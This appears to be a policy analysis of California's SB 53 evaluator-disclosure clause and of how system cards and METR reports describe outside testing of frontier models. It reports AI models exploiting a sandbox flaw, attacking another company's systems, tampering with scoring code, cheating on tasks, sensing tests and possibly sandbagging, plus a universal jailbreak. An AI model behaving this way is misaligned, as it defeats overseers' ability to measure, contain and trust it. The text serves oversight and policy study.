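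The developer's lawyers could still argue that a single sentence is enough, because the Act requires only a summary. They could also cite the same floor analysis, which describes the duty as reporting "whether the developer used third-parties in the assessments", something a "yes" would satisfy. However, the phrase also appears in the California Legislature (2025) analysis of the previous version of the bill, so the staff may have carried it over without considering the new wording.

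A fuller version would be "Before release, Example Labs tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks." This plausibly complies. It names the evaluator, which the clause does not expressly require, and the risk the evaluator examined. If the card lists every outside test, readers can infer that nobody outside the company tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. "Extent" could reasonably mean which risks were tested. It could also mean how thoroughly they were tested, and the sentence omits that Example Labs had only five days.

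The most informative version might read, "Example Labs spent five business days testing a checkpoint saved two weeks before release. It could read the chain of thought but not the system prompt, and we could remove confidential details from its report but not block publication." This clearly complies, and it would let a reader judge how much weight to give a clean result. It probably exceeds the legal minimum, because the legislature replaced an earlier text that required most of these details, and courts often take such a deletion as a sign that lawmakers did not intend to require what they removed.

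That argument is stronger for some details than for others. The July text used "extent" for the evaluator's access, and the final clause kept that word. A court could therefore decide that a developer must still indicate roughly how much access it gave. A court would find it much harder to read the publication terms into the final wording, because "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" does not refer to what happens after the test.

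The law does not define "extent" or "involved", and it does not assign any agency to define them. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations about incident reports, and the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about which models and companies the law should cover. Neither power applies to the contents of a transparency report, so a binding definition would probably have to come from a court or a new statute.

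### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact its transparency report when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted report for five years. A developer might, for example, withhold the fact that a named evaluator could alter a model's internals.

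A confidentiality promise in an NDA is not on the list of reasons for redaction. If the Act clearly required developers to publish access terms, a company could not avoid this just by making the terms confidential in its contract with the evaluator. In practice the redaction rule will rarely matter here, because a developer that writes a short summary has nothing to redact and need not explain what it left out. The rule also covers only documents that developers publish to meet the Act's publication duties, so it does not require anyone to tell the public when a developer cuts a passage from an evaluator's own report.

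The ban on false statements covers more than transparency reports, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

This could apply to some accounts of outside testing that satisfy the evaluator clause. For example, a developer might write, "Independent experts at Example Labs thoroughly tested the model for cyberattack risk and found no cause for concern", when the firm had told the developer that five days were too few to reach a conclusion. The sentence names the evaluator and the risk, but it misleads readers about both the test and its result. If the developer wrote only "Example Labs tested the model", the statement would be harder to challenge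 because it makes no claim about the test's quality.

The ban therefore discourages developers from exaggerating, but it also makes vague wording safer than detail. A company that states the number of days, the checkpoint and the information it shared has made several claims that could be wrong. An exemption for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances reduces this risk, so an honest mistake about a date should not lead to a penalty.

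### Penalties and enforcement in 2026

A large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant report, makes a forbidden statement or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The ban on misleading statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section covers only large ones.

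The maximum penalty for saying too little about evaluators is higher in the final Act than it was in July. The committee's July version capped the penalty at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger, and it gave the developer 30 days to correct a first violation without penalty. The final Act has a single cap and no such grace period. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct faults.

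Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so an evaluator who thinks a system card misdescribes its work cannot. The evaluator may also hesitate to alert the Attorney General, because the bill's final whistleblower rules protect only certain employees of the developer. Before September, the bill would have stopped developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. The committee noted that outside red-teamers (people who probe a model for weaknesses) and auditors had lost their protection.

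The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026 and concerned safeguards rather than evaluators. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that the model had reached the framework's high level of cybersecurity risk and that OpenAI had not added the protections against misaligned behaviour required at that level. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

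The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because, as he described it, the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The dispute shows how unclear wording can help a developer, and SB 53's phrase "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" is at least as open to argument as the wording of OpenAI's framework. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

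Later that year the office began investigating OpenAI on another matter. According to the state, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for evidence and said the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

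California sued OpenAI in November, as the California Department of Justice announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The complaint opens by alleging that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. These opening allegations do not concern what OpenAI published about outside evaluators, but the case suggests that California can use its general business laws against misleading statements about AI testing. Developers may therefore have to consider penalties beyond those in SB 53.

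The state was slow to help companies comply even with the law's clearer duties. In an undated guide for company lawyers, Gray and Noveroske wrote that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of SB 53 argued that a disclosure law suits a technology that changes quickly. Anthropic, which is bound by the law, preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It wrote that the Act would turn existing practice into a legal duty and keep companies from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic stood to benefit, since it already published detailed system cards and its rivals would now have to publish something too. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, considered the requirements small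 compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for disclosure laws in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A law that makes companies publish their practices can produce the evidence for better rules later. This is a reasonable argument against fixing the number of days for outside testing in a statute, because nobody yet knows how long a good test of the next generation of models will take.

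It is a poor argument for the clause California adopted. The July text was also a disclosure rule. It required developers to report the access they gave evaluators, without requiring them to give any particular access, and it would have produced much better evidence. Under the final wording, one developer can report the length of a test and another only the tester's name, so researchers will have little information for comparing the two.

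The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The paper quotes the Californian experts' own warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can distort what the public understands.

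If a system card states, under the evaluator clause, that Example Labs had three weeks and full access, the Attorney General cannot tell from the card whether this is true. Only the developer's staff and the evaluator know, and the evaluator may be bound by an NDA. The Attorney General can demand documents, as the subpoena to OpenAI shows, but first needs a reason for suspicion. The evaluator could provide one in a public statement if its contract allowed this. The abandoned audit would have made checks routine, though not before 2030.

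Singer and colleagues defend the Act as a first step and accept that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Publishing access terms would be an easy way to begin, because it requires no new auditors and developers already have the information.

### New York and federal law

In its July analysis, the Californian committee said New York's RAISE Act required independent audits of developers' compliance, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. The committee was comparing SB 53 with an early version of the New York bill, which was later amended. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer and colleagues describe the New York and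 Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could change what Californians learn about evaluators. A federal law that displaced the state's transparency reports and did not mention evaluators would remove even the requirement to report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A federal law could also restore what California dropped in 2025, by requiring developers to publish the time and extent of outside access and any limits on what evaluators may reveal.

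## What developers' system cards say about outside testing

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 clearly requires developers to publish the access terms of an outside test, so the public mostly learns what developers choose to disclose in their system cards and related posts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (the company behind the Grok models) all report that outsiders test their models. Of the nine passages compared below, seven give a risk area and five name an evaluator, but only one gives the length of the test and none gives the publication terms.

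### Where developers put the information

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both cover outside testing in section 1.5, "External testing". In both cards the next chapter starts on the following page, so the section is about a page long. Readers therefore know where to look for it, which SB 53 does not guarantee.

In its summary of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model is well below the company's human engineers at automating AI research, and adds that external testing by METR was consistent with this. In the card for a later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that during external testing "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

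Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing" and further sections with that title under three risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its assessments of loss of control, meaning a model escaping human oversight, have no such section. For smaller models, readers may need several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the evaluation approach, so they must work out whether a test described there also covered the newer model. Outside its cards, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode in a December 2025 post among the experts who test its models, including Gemini 3.

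OpenAI's disclosures are also spread across several documents. The company described the outside testing of its o3 model in a questionnaire that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which is mainly advice on how to run and report such tests, discusses two outside tests of GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, a blog post on the model's safety by MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, gives Apollo Research's testing window as roughly three days.

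xAI writes the least. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers third-party assessment in a paragraph of two sentences. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), outside testing comes up in the middle of a sentence about hacking.

The table compares these passages. A dash means the item is missing from the passage, though it may appear elsewhere in the card.

| Model and passage | Evaluators named | Risk area | Version tested | Time given | Information shared | Publication terms | Separate publication by the evaluator |
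|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, card summary | METR | Automated AI research | — | — | — | — | — |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, card summary | None ("a partner") | Sandbox security | — | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI o3, questionnaire | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, UK and US government institutes | Includes cyber, biological and chemical | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | — | — | — | — |
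| GPT-5.5, playbook | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Sandbagging; cyber safeguards | — | — | Model's reasoning (Apollo Research); harmful test requests (UK AISI) | — | OpenAI links to both evaluations |
| GPT-6 Astra, MindStudio's post | Apollo Research | — | — | Roughly three days | — | — | — |
| Gemini 3, company post | Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon, section headings | — | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation | — | — | — | — | — |
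| Grok 4, card | None | Cyber | — | — | — | — | — |
| Grok 4.20, card | None | Several, mainly catastrophic risk | Early checkpoint | — | — | — | — |

### What a reader can infer from a full and a thin passage

Of these system cards, OpenAI's for o3 gives the most detail on who tested what. It names METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and the British and American government institutes. OpenAI wrote that assessors received "early checkpoints, as well as the final launch candidate models".

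Because the passage names the evaluators, readers can look for their reports and judge their expertise. The reference to launch candidates reduces the worry that outsiders tested a different model from the one OpenAI released. But the passage gives no dates, so it would still be true if an evaluator had spent three weeks on an early checkpoint and one afternoon on the final candidate.

In the same answer, OpenAI says it reports evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". If a card omits an evaluator's findings, readers therefore cannot assume that the evaluator found nothing. OpenAI may have considered the findings irrelevant or been unable to publish them.

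The Grok 4.20 card gives much less detail. xAI writes, "We provide third-party evaluators with an early version of the checkpoint for testing", and adds that the work included red-teaming of the "refusal boundary", the line between requests the model answers and requests it declines, and covered several domains with a focus on catastrophic risk. This suggests that outsiders tested an unfinished model, and tested its refusals as well as its knowledge. But "early" could mean a week or three months before release, and refusals are among the easiest things for a developer to change in that time. The card's results open with xAI's own set of harmful requests, which the model almost always refused in chat, and a hurried reader could easily mistake this for the outsiders' result.

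The sentence in the Grok 4 card may be more of a problem, because xAI uses an outside test to support a claim about safety. The company acknowledges that Grok 4's hacking knowledge and skills are a significant step up from earlier models, but says third-party testing shows the model is less able than a human professional to carry out a complete cyberattack. This is the kind of result that depends most on access terms. The comparison is fairly strong evidence if the testers had a month and good software for the model to work with, but if they had two days and a chat window, Grok 4 might have done much better with more effort from them.

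In the Mythos 5.1 incident, the partner found a problem, so the missing details matter mainly for judging how serious it was. Those details include whether companies actually use that sandbox and whether the partner had told the model to look for weaknesses.

### How much the version and the time can matter

MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) of simulated cybersecurity challenges, compared with 60 of 499 (about 12%) for an earlier configuration.

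Suppose an outside evaluator has time for only 20 such runs, each independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁰, where *r* is the rate per run. That is about 92% for the earlier configuration and 8% for the later one. An evaluator testing the earlier configuration would probably report a problem that had almost disappeared by launch, while one testing the later configuration would probably report nothing even though the behaviour still occurred. A card that gave the evaluator's conclusion without the version or the number of runs would lead readers to overestimate the problem in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

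The three-day figure is also useful because Apollo Research looks for behaviour that a model may show rarely or try to hide, and a short window limits how many runs a team can study. MindStudio adds that, according to OpenAI's card, evaluators probably could not reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming of its own accord. OpenAI also states in the card that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, meaning how easily an observer can detect misbehaviour, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More days would not solve either problem, but both problems make a clean result from a brief test less reassuring.

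A system card's description of the version tested also has to include the safeguards around the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers independent organisations' tests of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The model refused some of their prompts, and others went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. A score labelled "Claude Fable 5" could therefore come partly or wholly from another model. These organisations tested the commercial product, but the same doubt applies to tests before release if the card gives only the model's name.

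### Unnamed testers

Google has been the best-known developer to cite outside testers without naming them. The clearest example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025 without a model card. When reporters asked about testing, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, records in its timeline *Open Letter Background Information* that Google published a card on 16 April that did not mention external testing, and that on 28 April it added a mention of "third party external testers" but gave no detail about who they were.

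The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, records a similar gap. Its entry on the Gemini app quotes Google's statement that "external raters" take part in red-teaming, and notes that Google doesn't name them. The phrase is even vaguer than "external testers", because a rater could be an expert in biological weapons or a contractor who scores answers for tone.

Google now names some of its outside testers, but a reader often cannot connect a name to a particular model and risk. The December 2025 post named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but it doesn't specify whether all three tested Gemini 3 or what each of them looked for. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) named four partners in a pilot test of a Gemini Flash Lite model: the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The same post described its other outside partners only by type, as "specialized research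 labs, civil society" and national AI institutes.

Like Google, xAI left its testers unnamed in both Grok passages, and Anthropic did the same in the passage on the Mythos 5.1 incident.

When a system card doesn't name an outside evaluator, readers cannot check whether the evaluator has relevant experience, has other business with the developer, or has published its own account. The evaluator also has a harder time correcting the record. If a card names METR and misdescribes its work, METR can object in public, subject to its contract, but an unnamed firm would first have to reveal that it was the tester, which its NDA may forbid.

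Evaluators can have good reasons to stay anonymous. A small firm with access to an unreleased model is an attractive target for thieves, and some evaluators may not want competitors or activists to know whom they work for. The developer could still describe the evaluator's expertise and publish the access terms. Google did something close to this for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. It didn't name its external groups, but it disclosed that they had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint for a number of weeks, through a chat interface and a programming interface, and that they could turn the safety filters down or off. Google's disclosure is more useful for judging a test that found no problems than the December 2025 post, which names the evaluators but gives none of the terms.

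### Government testers

Developers' accounts often mention UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and some include results. OpenAI credits CAISI with finding vulnerabilities in its AI agents by chaining several exploits, using methods from cybersecurity and machine learning. It also describes UK AISI's attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that the two organizations' work led to "concrete improvements" in its systems.

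The terms are harder to find. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that both teams had access to its systems "at various stages of model development". This is a welcome sign that the testing was more than a single check before launch, but the phrase could describe either a few days with two checkpoints or months of continuous access. OpenAI is a little more specific about o3, giving risk areas for each institute and mentioning the versions they received.

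Vague wording about government testing may do more harm than vague wording about private evaluators, because many readers will take "tested by the UK government" as a form of approval. UK AISI itself treats an evaluation as a snapshot and doesn't certify models as safe. Governments have a special reason to keep some results secret, since a test of whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon may draw on classified knowledge. That is a reason to withhold the questions and answers, but rarely a reason to withhold the number of days of testing or whether the institute tested the safeguards that the developer later shipped.

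In its playbook, OpenAI says that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts used OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, to build software that applied the pattern automatically. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. However, according to the article, UK AISI was unable to test whether the final configuration worked.

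Transformer's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release is a little too strong, since OpenAI also cited red-teaming by other outsiders. But blocking every jailbreak that testers have already verified is weaker evidence of safety than having the same experts attack the new safeguards and fail. Readers could make that distinction only because the limit on UK AISI's work became public. Otherwise, they would naturally have assumed that UK AISI found a flaw, OpenAI fixed it, and the institute was satisfied.

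It was unclear at first whether any government body had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI's timeline notes that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether UK AISI had been involved. Google later said that it had shared the model with the institute only after release, which it could have made clear from the start by giving a date.

### What developers say a report should contain

The developers' own guidance calls for much more information than most of these passages provide, though it omits several access terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's member firms approach outside assessment. One of its stated purposes is to build confidence in safety claims. The report distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow,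 from robustness assessments, in which they examine the claims with different methods.

System cards would be clearer if developers said whether outside testers ran their own experiments or only reviewed the developer's evidence. In its summary, Anthropic describes METR's testing of Mythos 5 as "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research. That agreement means more if METR ran separate experiments, because a review of Anthropic's evidence could share Anthropic's blind spots. The word "testing" suggests experiments, but Anthropic doesn't specify in that sentence which methods METR used or how much of the work was METR's own.

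OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, has a fuller version of the company's list of what assessments should disclose. Besides the system, methods, resources and validity checks, the fuller list includes the claim under test and the content of the tasks. "System" covers the model, its reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and harness (the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps).

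The playbook gives good reasons for these items. In one UK AISI evaluation of hacking ability, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that such a score should count as a lower bound on what the model can do. Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why reports should state what evaluators could see. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that a high score might block its deployment or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed that, in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test. The comparison cases contained no such signs.

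Of the table's columns, the playbook mainly covers the version tested. Its "budget" item includes "wall-clock time", but this means how long the model ran on a task, not how long the evaluator had access to the model. The list leaves out what documents the developer shared with the evaluator and who could review or block the report. It also omits the developer's influence on the method, even though OpenAI says elsewhere in the playbook that it advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. This probably improves the tests, since a weak harness can hide an ability, but readers should still be able to see which choices came from the developer.

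The playbook is also written mostly for evaluators, whose reports are supposed to contain these details, but evaluators have less freedom to publish than developers do.

### Do the reasons for silence cover dates and duration?

OpenAI makes its list of details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". In its answer about o3, it used the looser test of what was possible and relevant. According to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. Google's reason concerns the whole card, and it is weak for a model the public can already use.

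Security is a good reason to withhold jailbreaks and test questions, but disclosing that Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra does not help anyone attack the model. Google's August 2026 pilot suggests that developers can withhold the first kind of information and publish the second. Its cryptographic design keeps the evaluators' benchmark questions confidential, so that nobody can use them to improve a later model's scores, but Google still announced the partners and the type of model.

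Dates are slightly more sensitive, because a checkpoint's date could help a competitor estimate how long the developer spends on the final stages of training. The developer can avoid most of this risk by giving relative dates, such as "a checkpoint from two weeks before release", and it can wait until launch day to publish them. Google gave the month of the checkpoint for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it is hard to argue that such facts are inherently secret.

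A large team with its software ready can do more in four days than a small one can in three weeks, so a developer might object that the number of days alone is misleading. That is a reason to report the team's size and the amount of computing power too, because leaving out the number of days gives readers even less information. Legal caution probably also explains some of the omissions, though a company that keeps ordinary project records should have little trouble getting a start date right.

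Confidentiality is the broadest of the reasons and the easiest for a developer to extend. OpenAI's published contract excerpt counts the agreement's own terms as confidential, so an exception for "confidentiality concerns" could cover every access term in it. But the developer wrote that clause for its own protection and can waive it at any time, so if its NDA is the only obstacle to publishing the length of a test, the developer is choosing to keep the length secret.

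## METR's statements about its tests of OpenAI models

Some evaluators describe their access terms despite confidentiality agreements. The non-profit METR publishes reports on many of its tests, and in recent ones it describes the access it received and OpenAI's control over the text. METR lists evaluations of OpenAI models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and marks them all as partnerships with the developer. METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it model access and free usage.

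METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its staff give a model a set of software tasks, estimate how long each one takes a skilled person, and fit a curve relating that time to the model's success rate. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### The tests of 2025

In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. METR tested o3 and o4-mini over 15 days that April, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. OpenAI shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret them. METR considered the 15 days a "relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and said it had used only simple harnesses. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

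OpenAI's general statement that assessors also received the final launch candidates may not apply to METR, because the card's passage on METR mentions only "earlier checkpoints". A reader who saw only the general statement would probably assume that METR tested the released models.

METR detected cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts. In one task, the model successfully tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that outputs might not reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any access to that reasoning.

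METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR received all the key background information it requested and could read the model's reasoning in some assessments. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. When METR's staff read the reasoning themselves, they found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach. In one run, it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

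OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about matters that METR could not observe, such as whether training had put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's report was less clear than OpenAI's card about which GPT-5 model METR had tested. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online comment that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that this "would be good to specify".

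METR gives its fullest timeline in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November.

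METR describes this as two weeks of evaluation, but it collected all the results in the report after the bug warning, except those it clearly attributes to an early checkpoint. The main results therefore come from the last week before publication, and METR had only two days between the warning and the preliminary report. Readers would not have known this if METR had stated only the two-week total.

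The same report shows how much "access to the chain of thought" can vary. METR could see the model's reasoning from 5 November, but only through a connection without zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI could store what METR sent and received. METR examined the reasoning in 81 transcripts and called the sample very limited. It doesn't link the sample's size to the lack of zero data retention, but an evaluator has good reason not to send private test questions through a connection that lets the developer keep them.

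The table compares these tests with the one METR reported in June 2026.

| Model | Version tested | Time | Chain of thought | Information from OpenAI | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Not mentioned | Some internal test results, with context | Not mentioned in OpenAI's card |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking, checkpoint not specified | 3 weeks | In some assessments | Background information, checklist answers | OpenAI reviewed the report |
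| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Early and final checkpoints | 2 weeks, with dates | Yes, 81 transcripts examined | Checklist answers, benchmark scores | OpenAI's approval required |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Not stated | Yes, unsummarised | Setup guide, questionnaire answers, benchmark scores, internal incidents | OpenAI's approval required |

### The GPT-5.6 Sol statement, line by line

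METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol lists four things that OpenAI provided.

The first is access to "both the final checkpoint and a 'railfree' version". METR doesn't define "railfree", but the word presumably means that OpenAI had removed the usual refusals and filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* fits this reading, since its experts used a railfree variant to see how the model responds to biology questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. METR doesn't say which version produced which results.

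The second item is the model's "raw chain-of-thought", meaning that METR saw the reasoning itself instead of a summary, which can leave out the evidence an evaluator is looking for. METR doesn't report how many transcripts it read, though it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The next item is a guide to setting up the Codex harness "for third-party assessors". METR doesn't say whether it used the Codex harness for its main results, and the cheating rate it reports comes from its own harness. The developer's harness is not always the better choice. When METR tried Codex on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it made a preliminary estimate that the model's time horizon was below one hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness.

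The last item is OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for a separate exercise, its pilot Frontier Risk Report. They serve the same purpose as the earlier checklist. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table summarising OpenAI's assurances and said that it had not verified them. In the GPT-5.6 Sol post, METR says that OpenAI answered the questionnaire but doesn't summarise the answers.

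METR gives no start date, duration, team size or number of runs. OpenAI evidently doesn't always treat such facts as secret, since it writes in the GPT-5.6 system card that four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June 2026 and tested its safeguards for more than a month.

OpenAI's summary of METR's work in that card omits all four items, as well as the time-horizon estimates and the fact that OpenAI had to approve METR's post. It adds OpenAI's own suggestion that the model's cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. The card links to METR's post, which readers need in order to learn the conditions of the test.

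### One model, three time horizons

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

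| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest of the three new estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheats as successes had raised the estimate by only about 38%, from 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR doesn't consider any of the three new estimates a robust measurement.

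The access terms make some explanations for this spread unlikely. METR had the final checkpoint, so an unfinished model is probably not the cause. It could also use the railfree version to check for refusals. Access to the raw reasoning should have helped it recognise cheating, although UK AISI found in its own tests that models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. METR may therefore have counted some cheats as honest successes, which would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high.

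Most of the spread comes from a scoring decision, unrelated to access, about whether a model that reaches the answer by cheating has shown the ability being tested. METR also had too few useful results on long tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit equal to more than five years of full-time work. The wording of prompts and task instructions may also have affected the cheating rate. More documents from OpenAI would not have solved these problems, because METR would have needed to close the loopholes in its tasks, write new long ones and run the model again.

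All of that takes time, but the post doesn't say how long the test lasted, which is the main access term it omits. The wide range may partly reflect a rushed test if METR had five days, but would suggest that the task suite could no longer measure such a model if METR had five weeks. METR says only that it "initiated" an evaluation on these tasks, which leaves open whether it finished.

### OpenAI's right to block conclusions

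In a note on its independence at the start of the GPT-5.6 Sol post, METR says it worked under a standard NDA. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". A right of approval lets a company prevent publication, not only ask for changes. The involvement of communications staff is notable because they usually look after a company's public image, though METR doesn't report that they asked for anything on those grounds.

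In a footnote, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI's review was meant to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety or risk. The review did not lead METR to change its "conclusions, takeaways or tone" or to make any other changes it considered problematic. METR was also free to publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public. But it acknowledges that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

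Despite the informal understanding, OpenAI had the legal right to act differently from how METR expected. This would matter most if METR reached a conclusion that could delay a launch or embarrass the company, and OpenAI would then also have the strongest reason to use that right.

That right probably covered METR's most important conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone can now run software tasks on the public model and publish the scores. But METR didn't trust its own scores, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed the model's misbehavior in internal use, which suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If the same private material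 had led METR to an alarming conclusion, OpenAI could have kept it from the public.

In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR also said that confidential information from OpenAI had helped to justify its estimate that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. Readers cannot check that information. If it had pointed to a much higher limit, OpenAI could have blocked METR from sharing its conclusion.

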